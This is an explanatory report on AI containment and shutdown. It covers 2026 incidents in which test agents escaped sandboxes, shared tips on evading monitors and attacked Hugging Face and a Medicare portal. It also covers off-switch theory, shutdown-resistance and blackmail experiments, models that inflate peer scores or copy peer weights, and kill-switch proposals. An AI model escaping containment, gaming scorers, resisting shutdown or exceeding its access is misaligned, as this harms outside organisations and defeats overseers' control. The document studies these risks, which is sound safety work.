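In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. For many of the tasks, it had disabled internet access and kept the agents separate from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents got around both restrictions. They worked in sandboxes but sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal service that supplied it. That service was connected to the internet. The agents found flaws in it and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach outside websites.

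An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. In early July, heavy activity by the agents took the service down, and security staff repaired and rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board or understand the implications of the agents' internet access. They let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to get online and set up another message board.

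The tests came from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 exercises in breaking into software. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigated that week of activity in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. The main motive seems to have been a kind of reward hacking, since the agents hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

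OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. Of the 533 agents active there while the attack was growing, over 90% soon took part, although OpenAI published messages from a few that declined. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential material from their report. OpenAI has accepted their figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

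OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alert about unusual activity on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it connected that activity to the break-in, and it said so publicly the next day.

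The known damage was modest. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models. When the article appeared, the company was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

OpenAI's agents may also have been using a public website for the same purpose. Fortune (2026) described a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, which found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki over about two months. The agents shared tips on cheating and on avoiding human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, though account names alone prove little. The case still illustrates a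 weakness of filters. Many websites that an agent can read also let visitors write, so an agent that is allowed to look things up may also be able to publish.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The review had missed some records, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

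An outside firm had built all four exercises, and a misconfiguration left its machines connected to the internet, so no model had to break out. Claude had been told that there was no connection. Each exercise asked it to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and Claude looked for the text on real machines. In the worst case, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

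In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had been told they were offline and so took the real systems for simulated ones. By September, it thought this explanation too generous to the models, which had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An unreleased model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, but in most replays it went on attacking.

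The false statement that there was no internet connection may have made things worse. People who believe a machine is offline have less reason to watch it, and a model told the same thing may treat everything it finds as simulated. Anthropic suggested in July that the models might have behaved differently if the instructions had said that internet access was available.

OpenAI reported a similar mistake, in which a misconfigured environment gave its models access to the public internet during tests by outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different problem at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

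### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June 2026. No sandbox had failed, as researchers had asked the agent to use the internet to find out about public spending on medicines. After trying various ways of getting the information, it gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had opened both public and non-public files. By late September the government had found no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal information.

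OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing records of misbehaviour by its models. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

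This was the least dramatic of the incidents, but probably the biggest problem for the objection. The agent was doing the kind of research that millions of people now give to such agents, and it needed an internet connection to do it. Nobody had broken into anything to get the agent online, and the task was not a hacking exercise.

### Would an air gap have held?

| Incident | Intended access | How the models got online | Would an air gap have prevented it? |
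|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | None for many tasks | Through flaws in an internal service with its own connection | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's four cases | None | A misconfiguration had left the connection open | Almost certainly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open | The testers had allowed it | Yes, but it would have been a different test |
| Medicare portal | Open | The task required it | Yes, but the agent could not have done the task |

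Several experts blamed the engineering. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap its tests, though he said he did not know the details of its set-up. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, thought the tests were not well sandboxed or monitored. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agents had not invented a new kind of hacking. On this view, the incidents are embarrassing but are weak evidence about whether confinement can work. Anthropic believes none of its four cases would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended, and this seems right.

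OpenAI could also have monitored the tests better. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. When the company later applied the current version to the records, it found that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. With that warning, staff might have been able to stop the agents even though the sandbox was leaky.

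Other details support a more pessimistic reading. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it worked. The agents got through by combining flaws nobody had known about. After the repair in July, they were back online within days. Engineers can fix the faults they know of, but a more capable model may find others first. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

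The pessimistic reading is convincing for filtered connections. The filter and every service it lets the machine reach are software, so the barrier is only as secure as the weakest of them. The reading is much less convincing for air gaps, because an air gap contains no software to attack and none of the machines in these incidents was behind one. The 2026 incidents therefore do little to strengthen or weaken Bostrom's 2014 doubts about air gaps, which remain a plausible argument about machines far more capable than any that exist.

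But the incidents are evidence that people can't always tell whether a machine is offline. Anthropic and its contractor believed their test machines had no connection, and they were wrong for months before anyone checked. Real air gaps have also failed because of human habits. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The site's control computers were not connected to the internet, and the worm is thought to have reached them on portable drives. Skilled people had designed Stuxnet to get in, whereas an AI would be trying to get out. It would still depend on somebody carrying something across the gap, but people would do that every day because they want its answers.

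A real air gap looks practical for dangerous tests. OpenAI left its service reachable so that agents could install software, but engineers could copy a fixed set of software onto the test machines beforehand. The tests would be somewhat less realistic, and might underestimate what a model could do outside a sealed network. Anthropic has asked the field to discuss how to weigh the realism of a live connection against its risks.

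The larger limitation is that companies test models in order to release them. An air gap protects the world during the test, but the developer then connects the same model to its customers' browsers and files. The developer can hold the model back if the test reveals a danger, which would improve safety. But the test won't reveal the danger if the model behaves well only while it is confined, which was Bostrom's worry about the treacherous turn. Tests can also miss a danger when the model isn't scheming, as with Mythos 5, where Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

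The objection has held up well as a precaution. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, advised people in August not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to have a human review what they do. OpenAI has promised stricter isolation and clearer rules for stopping a test that goes wrong. Its new controls are meant to prevent a model from reaching the internet by breaking into a single service. These controls are better filters, and they apply to research and testing, while the agents that OpenAI sells still need the web to do their work.

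## "Switch it off": would a machine resist?

People who doubt that anyone can keep an AI offline often suggest turning it off instead. Turing raised the idea on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, in a talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?". He said that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species ought to feel greatly humbled.

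Turing mentioned the off switch only in passing and did not discuss whether a machine would resist. Elsewhere in the talk, he accepted that a computer can only do what people order it to do, but pointed out that people may not know what their orders will lead to. A machine could therefore resist shutdown while following its program exactly, if the programmers had overlooked one of the program's consequences.

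Later versions have been more cheerful. Then US President Barack Obama discussed AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview that *Wired* published online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson used to say he would simply unplug a troublesome machine, but later changed his mind.

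Russell, who quotes Turing's remark, gave the best-known reply, which is that a superintelligent machine would have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it. Like Bostrom, he thinks it would do so even without a fear of death, because it can't finish its task while it is off. As he likes to put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He adds that people can't "just switch it off" any more than they can beat AlphaGo, a champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. This comparison assumes that the machine is playing against us. Researchers have since examined that assumption, first with mathematics and then with experiments.

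### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, turned the disagreement into a small mathematical problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can act at once, bypassing the person's off switch; announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or turn the robot off; or turn itself off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know for certain what that is.

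Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +50 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −50. If the robot is off, nothing happens, so the value is zero.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +50 | −50 | 10 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who judges correctly | +50 | 0 | 30 |

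Waiting is worth three times as much as acting, because the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of what the good cases add to the average (0.6 × 50 = 30) and what the bad cases would subtract from it (0.4 × 50 = 20). Here it is 20, the difference between waiting and acting at once.

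The robot has a reason to keep the switch because the person's decision is evidence of whether the action is good. It would have no such reason to keep a switch that lightning might trip, since lightning would stop good and bad actions alike.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 50 × e, or 30 − 50e. If the person errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 25. At e = 0.4 it is worth 10, the same as acting at once. If e is any higher, the person is better off when the robot acts without waiting for their decision.

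The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting should defer to anyone who errs less often than it would. A robot 95% sure that the action was good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time, and a completely certain robot would have no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch. In their model of human error, people err mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer than a constant error rate does.

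The result supports both sides. Goals and intelligence are not enough to make a machine resist, since this robot has both and usually leaves its switch alone. But it has less reason to do so as it becomes more confident relative to its overseers, and a superintelligence would presumably be right more often than they are about most things. It could also be confident but wrong, which is when people would most want the switch to work.

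Later papers made the game more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and its main theorem reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the robot and the person each know things the other doesn't. In such cases, the robot can sometimes serve the person better by not waiting, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, a robot that has noticed a gas leak but has no way to explain this might do better to act than to defer to somebody who hasn't noticed it.

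The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to build the robot in the game. That robot cares only about what is good for the person, and a developer who could reliably give a machine that aim would already have solved most of the problem. Russell wants the field to work towards such machines and to stop building ones that pursue a fixed objective. Until the field succeeds, the game describes a machine worth aiming for but doesn't predict how existing machines will behave.

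### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considered agents that need not care about people. The aim is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and is otherwise good at its job. Influence includes causing a shutdown, since an agent that preferred to be off might misbehave on purpose so that people would press the button.

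The first theorem is that an agent which prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent which prefers the opposite outcome will try to get someone to press it. Thornley requires only that the agent act as if it had such preferences. The conditions seem innocuous: the agent's preferences are consistent, it thinks at least one step ahead, it would rather have a better chance of getting what it prefers, and it doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself. This version also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by tampering.

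The theorem matters much only if agents usually care how long they run, and Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful ones will. An agent whose job is to discover facts, for example, might run for a short or long time and find anything from zero to five facts in either case. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it can also rank every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button. According to the third theorem, an agent that will give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. This is an awkward trade-off because patience also helps make an agent useful for long tasks.

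In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) does not dispute the proof of the first theorem but thinks it leaves out the most important event, someone asking the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. As in the off-switch game, an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. And an agent that cared about people's wishes would not be indifferent to tampering with the button, so one of the theorem's conditions would fail.

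Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that developers could ever be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He is right to the extent that the theorem alone does not lead to catastrophe. But his answer depends on the agent giving people's wishes at least some weight, and the wider argument about misaligned goals gives reason to doubt that it would.

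Thorstad makes a related complaint about a theorem published in 2023 by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have picked up any goal that fits its behaviour in training. Under this assumption, they can construct unfamiliar situations in which an agent would very probably avoid shutdown, because many more of the possible goals favour staying on. Thorstad objects that learning carries over to new cases. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson to know not to take an unattended albino snake. Language models also apply what they learn quite broadly, so the assumption of equal likelihood looks too pessimistic, although they do not always generalise as their developers hoped.

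Thornley intended the theorems as a guide to solutions, since a developer who wants an agent to leave the button alone has to break one of the conditions. Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tried this in 2026 with small programs that collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a certain square makes the game last longer. The programs learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and they chose the length of the game more or less at random.

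Thorstad thinks Cullen's programs give up too much. In a game that lasts two moves, or five if the program presses the button, an ordinary program will often press it and collect both coins. Cullen's programs would settle for the short game about half the time, however many coins the longer one offered. This is a real drawback when the machine is supposed to decide how long to work. It matters much less when people decide, because the programs still do well in the time they get.

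### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

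Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. They had been clearly instructed to solve the problems but not yet told to accept a shutdown, and the shutdown notice conflicted with that instruction. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

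Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. Researchers on the company's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, also read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted.

| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Only the task and the shutdown notice | 7% |
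| It might receive a notice and should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The 7% makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around first or trying to hand in answers early, while Palisade counted only successful evasion. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, with no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting.

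Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. When it failed to comply despite a warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress, and in 89% of those runs its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. The team still saw a real danger of accidents, because users can't foresee every conflict between their instructions, and did not claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

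Many readers took this as a refutation of Palisade. The experimenters replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they too thought the models were mainly trying to complete the task. They also said that telling the models to put shutdown above everything else had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They had found the behaviour in roughly the second set-up they tried, without a long search for a trick prompt.

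The two teams therefore agree about the cause but not about how much it matters. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is just what people worried about AI had predicted with the coffee argument, a simple case of instrumental convergence. On this view, a clear instruction can fix one such case, but nobody can write an instruction for every case in advance. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency to stay on.

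Both points seem right. Several of these models resisted shutdown even though nobody deliberately gave them a self-preservation instinct, which counts against the claim that machines will resist only if someone designs them to. But in most of the models, a plain one-sentence instruction was enough to outweigh the incentive to resist, and nothing in Russell's argument suggests it would be so easy. His argument is about a superintelligence that pursues only one objective. Current language models are trained extensively to follow instructions, and they give weight to the latest instruction as well as to the task.

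### Blackmail, and models that protect other models

The maths tests gave models no chance to do anything very bad. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes harsher tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which 16 models handled email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down and replace it. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and the lowest rate among five leading models from five companies was 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. The models did so about 60% of the time on average, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

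When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, so the threat made a difference. They had also closed off gentler options. In some versions, for example, the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Salib expects that many of the models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The 96% is therefore the rate in a situation that the researchers designed to leave few alternatives, and it is almost no evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail its manager.

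In one version, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its successor would have the same goals. Models still misbehaved at high rates, which is hard to explain as just an attempt to finish a task. In a run where Claude Opus 4 had received a similar assurance, it wrote that it could not verify the claim. This is better evidence of something like self-preservation than the maths tests are, although a model may also be producing the behaviour that such a dramatic story seems to call for.

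Models behaved better when they suspected they were being tested, and Salib infers that they might behave worse in real life. That is a reasonable worry, but the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so whatever made a model suspicious in a given run may also have made it more careful.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on blackmail and other secret efforts by models to avoid shutdown. The behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the original goal. It dropped to almost nothing without such language, which companies hardly ever use in practice. This is hard to reconcile with Salib's description of the nudges in Anthropic's scenarios as gentle or absent, though the difference may depend on what counts as a nudge.

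A few weeks later, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, published a study in which models resisted the shutdown of *other* models. The study used no language that stressed a goal. According to Kahn, seven models worked at a fictional AI company, where each had to assess another model or manage the files that stored it. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody asked the models to prevent that.

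All seven models protected the other model at significant rates. Some inflated its test scores, some interfered with the shutdown mechanism, and some copied its files to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of runs when it had a history of good cooperation with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the job openly and called the shutdown unethical. Models also protected others with which they had a history of poor cooperation, though less often. The researchers repeated one scenario with software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the files.

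Russell's argument doesn't predict this result, because the assessor's own operation was not at stake and protecting the other model meant doing its assigned job badly. Song told Kahn that the team did not know the reason. The paper suggests role-playing, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of "harm" learned in safety training, or possibly a real motive to preserve the other model. Whatever the cause, the result matters for companies that use one AI system to supervise another, because the supervisor may not report faults that would justify a shutdown. Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of those runs and in 1% of runs when it was alone.

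### Would they resist if it mattered?

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and does not expect sceptics to deny that some future models probably will too unless developers act. But Thorstad thinks the evidence does not establish that a machine would resist shutdown when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. The wider argument needs that claim, because a machine that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some arithmetic does little harm.

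Thorstad gives four reasons, all concerning Palisade's tests. Continuing the maths problems would have hurt no one, so the tests show little about what a model would do if it knew that continuing would hurt people. The tests were also one study of one task. Most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, one of the thirteen models, which already had a poor reputation for safety. Finally, Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance in the three models it tested.

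The point about stakes is the strongest. Off-switch theory gives a reason to expect that a machine that cares at all about people will be more willing to stop when the stakes are high, and Palisade did not test this. But Anthropic's oxygen scenario did involve a serious harm, and most models still cancelled the alert in many runs. One simulated death in an implausible story is far from extinction, but the result weakens the hope that models will reliably hold back when someone could get hurt.

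The complaint about a single study was fair when applied to Palisade alone, but the blackmail and Berkeley experiments have since made it less important. The complaint about Grok 4 understates how much the other models resisted. Two of them, o3 and GPT-5, also resisted in around nine runs out of ten, and the problem narrowed to Grok 4 only after they were told not to. Clearer instructions may not be enough, because Google DeepMind did not test its wording on Grok 4, and an operator in an emergency may not have written the right instruction beforehand.

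Thorstad's main conclusion still stands after these replies. No experiment has shown a model resisting shutdown to continue something it had good reason to think would be catastrophic for humanity. Researchers could test this more directly with simulated disasters and clear, urgent requests to stop. A good record in such tests would be valuable, but it would not rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn.

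### Requests to stop during ordinary work

The newest evidence is less dramatic and probably more useful. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), inserted requests to stop into recorded programming sessions and looked at what a model did next. They tested seven models on 150 sessions, using six kinds of request at ten positions in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a warning that the budget had nearly run out. A model could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its authorised operator.

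Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one standard set of programming problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks. The next table gives the results for those tasks. Its last column covers fake stop requests that the researchers hid in files the model had to read, where stopping is a mistake.

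| Model | Kept going, with signature check | Kept going, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

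People who say "switch it off" rarely mention that if an agent obeys every request to stop, anyone who can put text in front of it can stop it. An agent that guards against this may ignore its real operator. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but without a way to check signatures it also carried on after nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check, it complied with every genuine request. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the orders, which engineers know how to deal with.

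Caution does not explain all of the failures. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The reason models gave most often there was that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In nearly a fifth of the failures in these sessions, however, the model agreed to stop but chose the wrong command for doing so. Excluding those cases would lower the failure rate from 1.4% to about 1.1%.

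Grok 4.6 did much better here than Grok 4 did in Palisade's tests. The tests are too different to show that its developer fixed the problem, but the low rates across the leading models count in favour of the sceptics. The models are also less likely than in most tests to have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The developers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as genuine transcripts from a comparison set (0.81), while the standard problems scored around 0.95 or higher.

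A rate of about 1% could still matter when a company runs many agents. The investigators in the Hugging Face case counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. If that many agents each received one request to stop and 1.4% ignored it, about 17 would carry on. An operator could ask again, or end the programs without asking.

The tests also begin only after a request to stop has arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would get a perfect score. They tested only goals that the models received as part of the task, and a model that had picked up a misaligned goal in training might resist more. There is some evidence that agents can interfere before anyone asks them to stop. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring,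 and said it had no satisfying explanation.

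## Switching it off: could people do it, and would they?

If an agent ignores a request to stop, its operator can still end the program. A running model is a set of chips doing calculations with a large file of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. When the chips stop, the model stops, whatever its goals, so a model that would resist shutdown may have no way to do so. Whether it gets shut down depends on where its copies are running, who controls those computers, and whether people are willing to stop something they use.

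### From one server room to everybody's computers

Stopping a model is simple when one company runs it on its own servers. Hall asked several experts about this in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, called a local switch "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He thought such a switch would be enough for the incidents seen so far. The Hugging Face attack fits this view. The agents were acting on another company's servers, but they were running at OpenAI, which could stop them there.

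A popular AI service runs as many copies in several data centres, and the software that manages them starts a new copy when one fails, because customers expect the service to survive a power cut. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) therefore warned that there is no single plug to pull. The company's staff can still shut the service down by telling the managing software to stop every copy or, if that fails, by having each data centre cut the power.

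The quicker method works only while staff control the managing software. By 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines used in its tests. An administrator can usually stop a cluster's programs and lock other people out. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to prevent a shutdown, and the company began stopping the tests that day. But a software off switch is only as secure as its passwords, so a physical one is worth having as well.

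For many agents, the model runs on the developer's servers, while the scaffolding that carries out its commands runs on a customer's computer. If the developer cuts off the model, no new commands arrive, but programs the agent has already started may keep running, and any passwords it has collected will still work. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" for this problem. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account, and it then blocks the agent's credentials. The switch can't help with systems the customer doesn't control.

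Downloadable models are much harder to stop, because some developers publish their models' weights and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove them but could not delete them from people's computers. A search for the largest models could begin with the data centres that have the expensive chips they need, but smaller models run on laptops.

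Vermeer called doing any of this on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". He has also explored the speculative idea of "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. That would mean relying on one set of powerful agents to stop another.

Hall's other experts were less comfortable with the idea of a switch. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, preferred to speak of a set of measures for stopping, isolating or safely degrading a system, and thought they would be useless unless a company had decided beforehand when to apply them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, found the metaphor too simple for so many interconnected technologies. These views are compatible with Vermeer's. Unplugging one known machine is easy, but in an emergency people may not know which machine to unplug, or realize that they should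 unplug one.

### Kill-switch proposals in 2026

President Donald Trump has sounded confident about stopping AI. Axios quoted him as saying that we "always have something to stop them", and he imagined using "a little gear" on a robot he didn't like. He had earlier spoken in favour of a kill switch, and Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called him "exactly right". But according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he wrote in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. However smart the president, a shutdown order would work only if somebody had kept the means to carry it out.

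Two members of the House of Representatives want to require companies to keep the means to switch off their AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. They cited the attack as a reason for the bill but had not written it in response. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

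The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to a company that offers others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could appeal the order but would have to obey it in the meantime.

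Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, pursuit of goals that the system's developer or operator did not intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had already happened. This is a limited weakness, because an AI that hid from its monitors would count even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

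The exclusions matter more, because an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted this and added that OpenAI had not released the model involved. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it might not cover the incident its sponsors used to promote it.

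Downloadable models are another gap. The bill covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, and it mentions published weights only as a factor for the Secretary to consider when updating the definitions each year. A company that published its weights and earned little from them would probably be exempt. Covering such a company would achieve little anyway, since it could not switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

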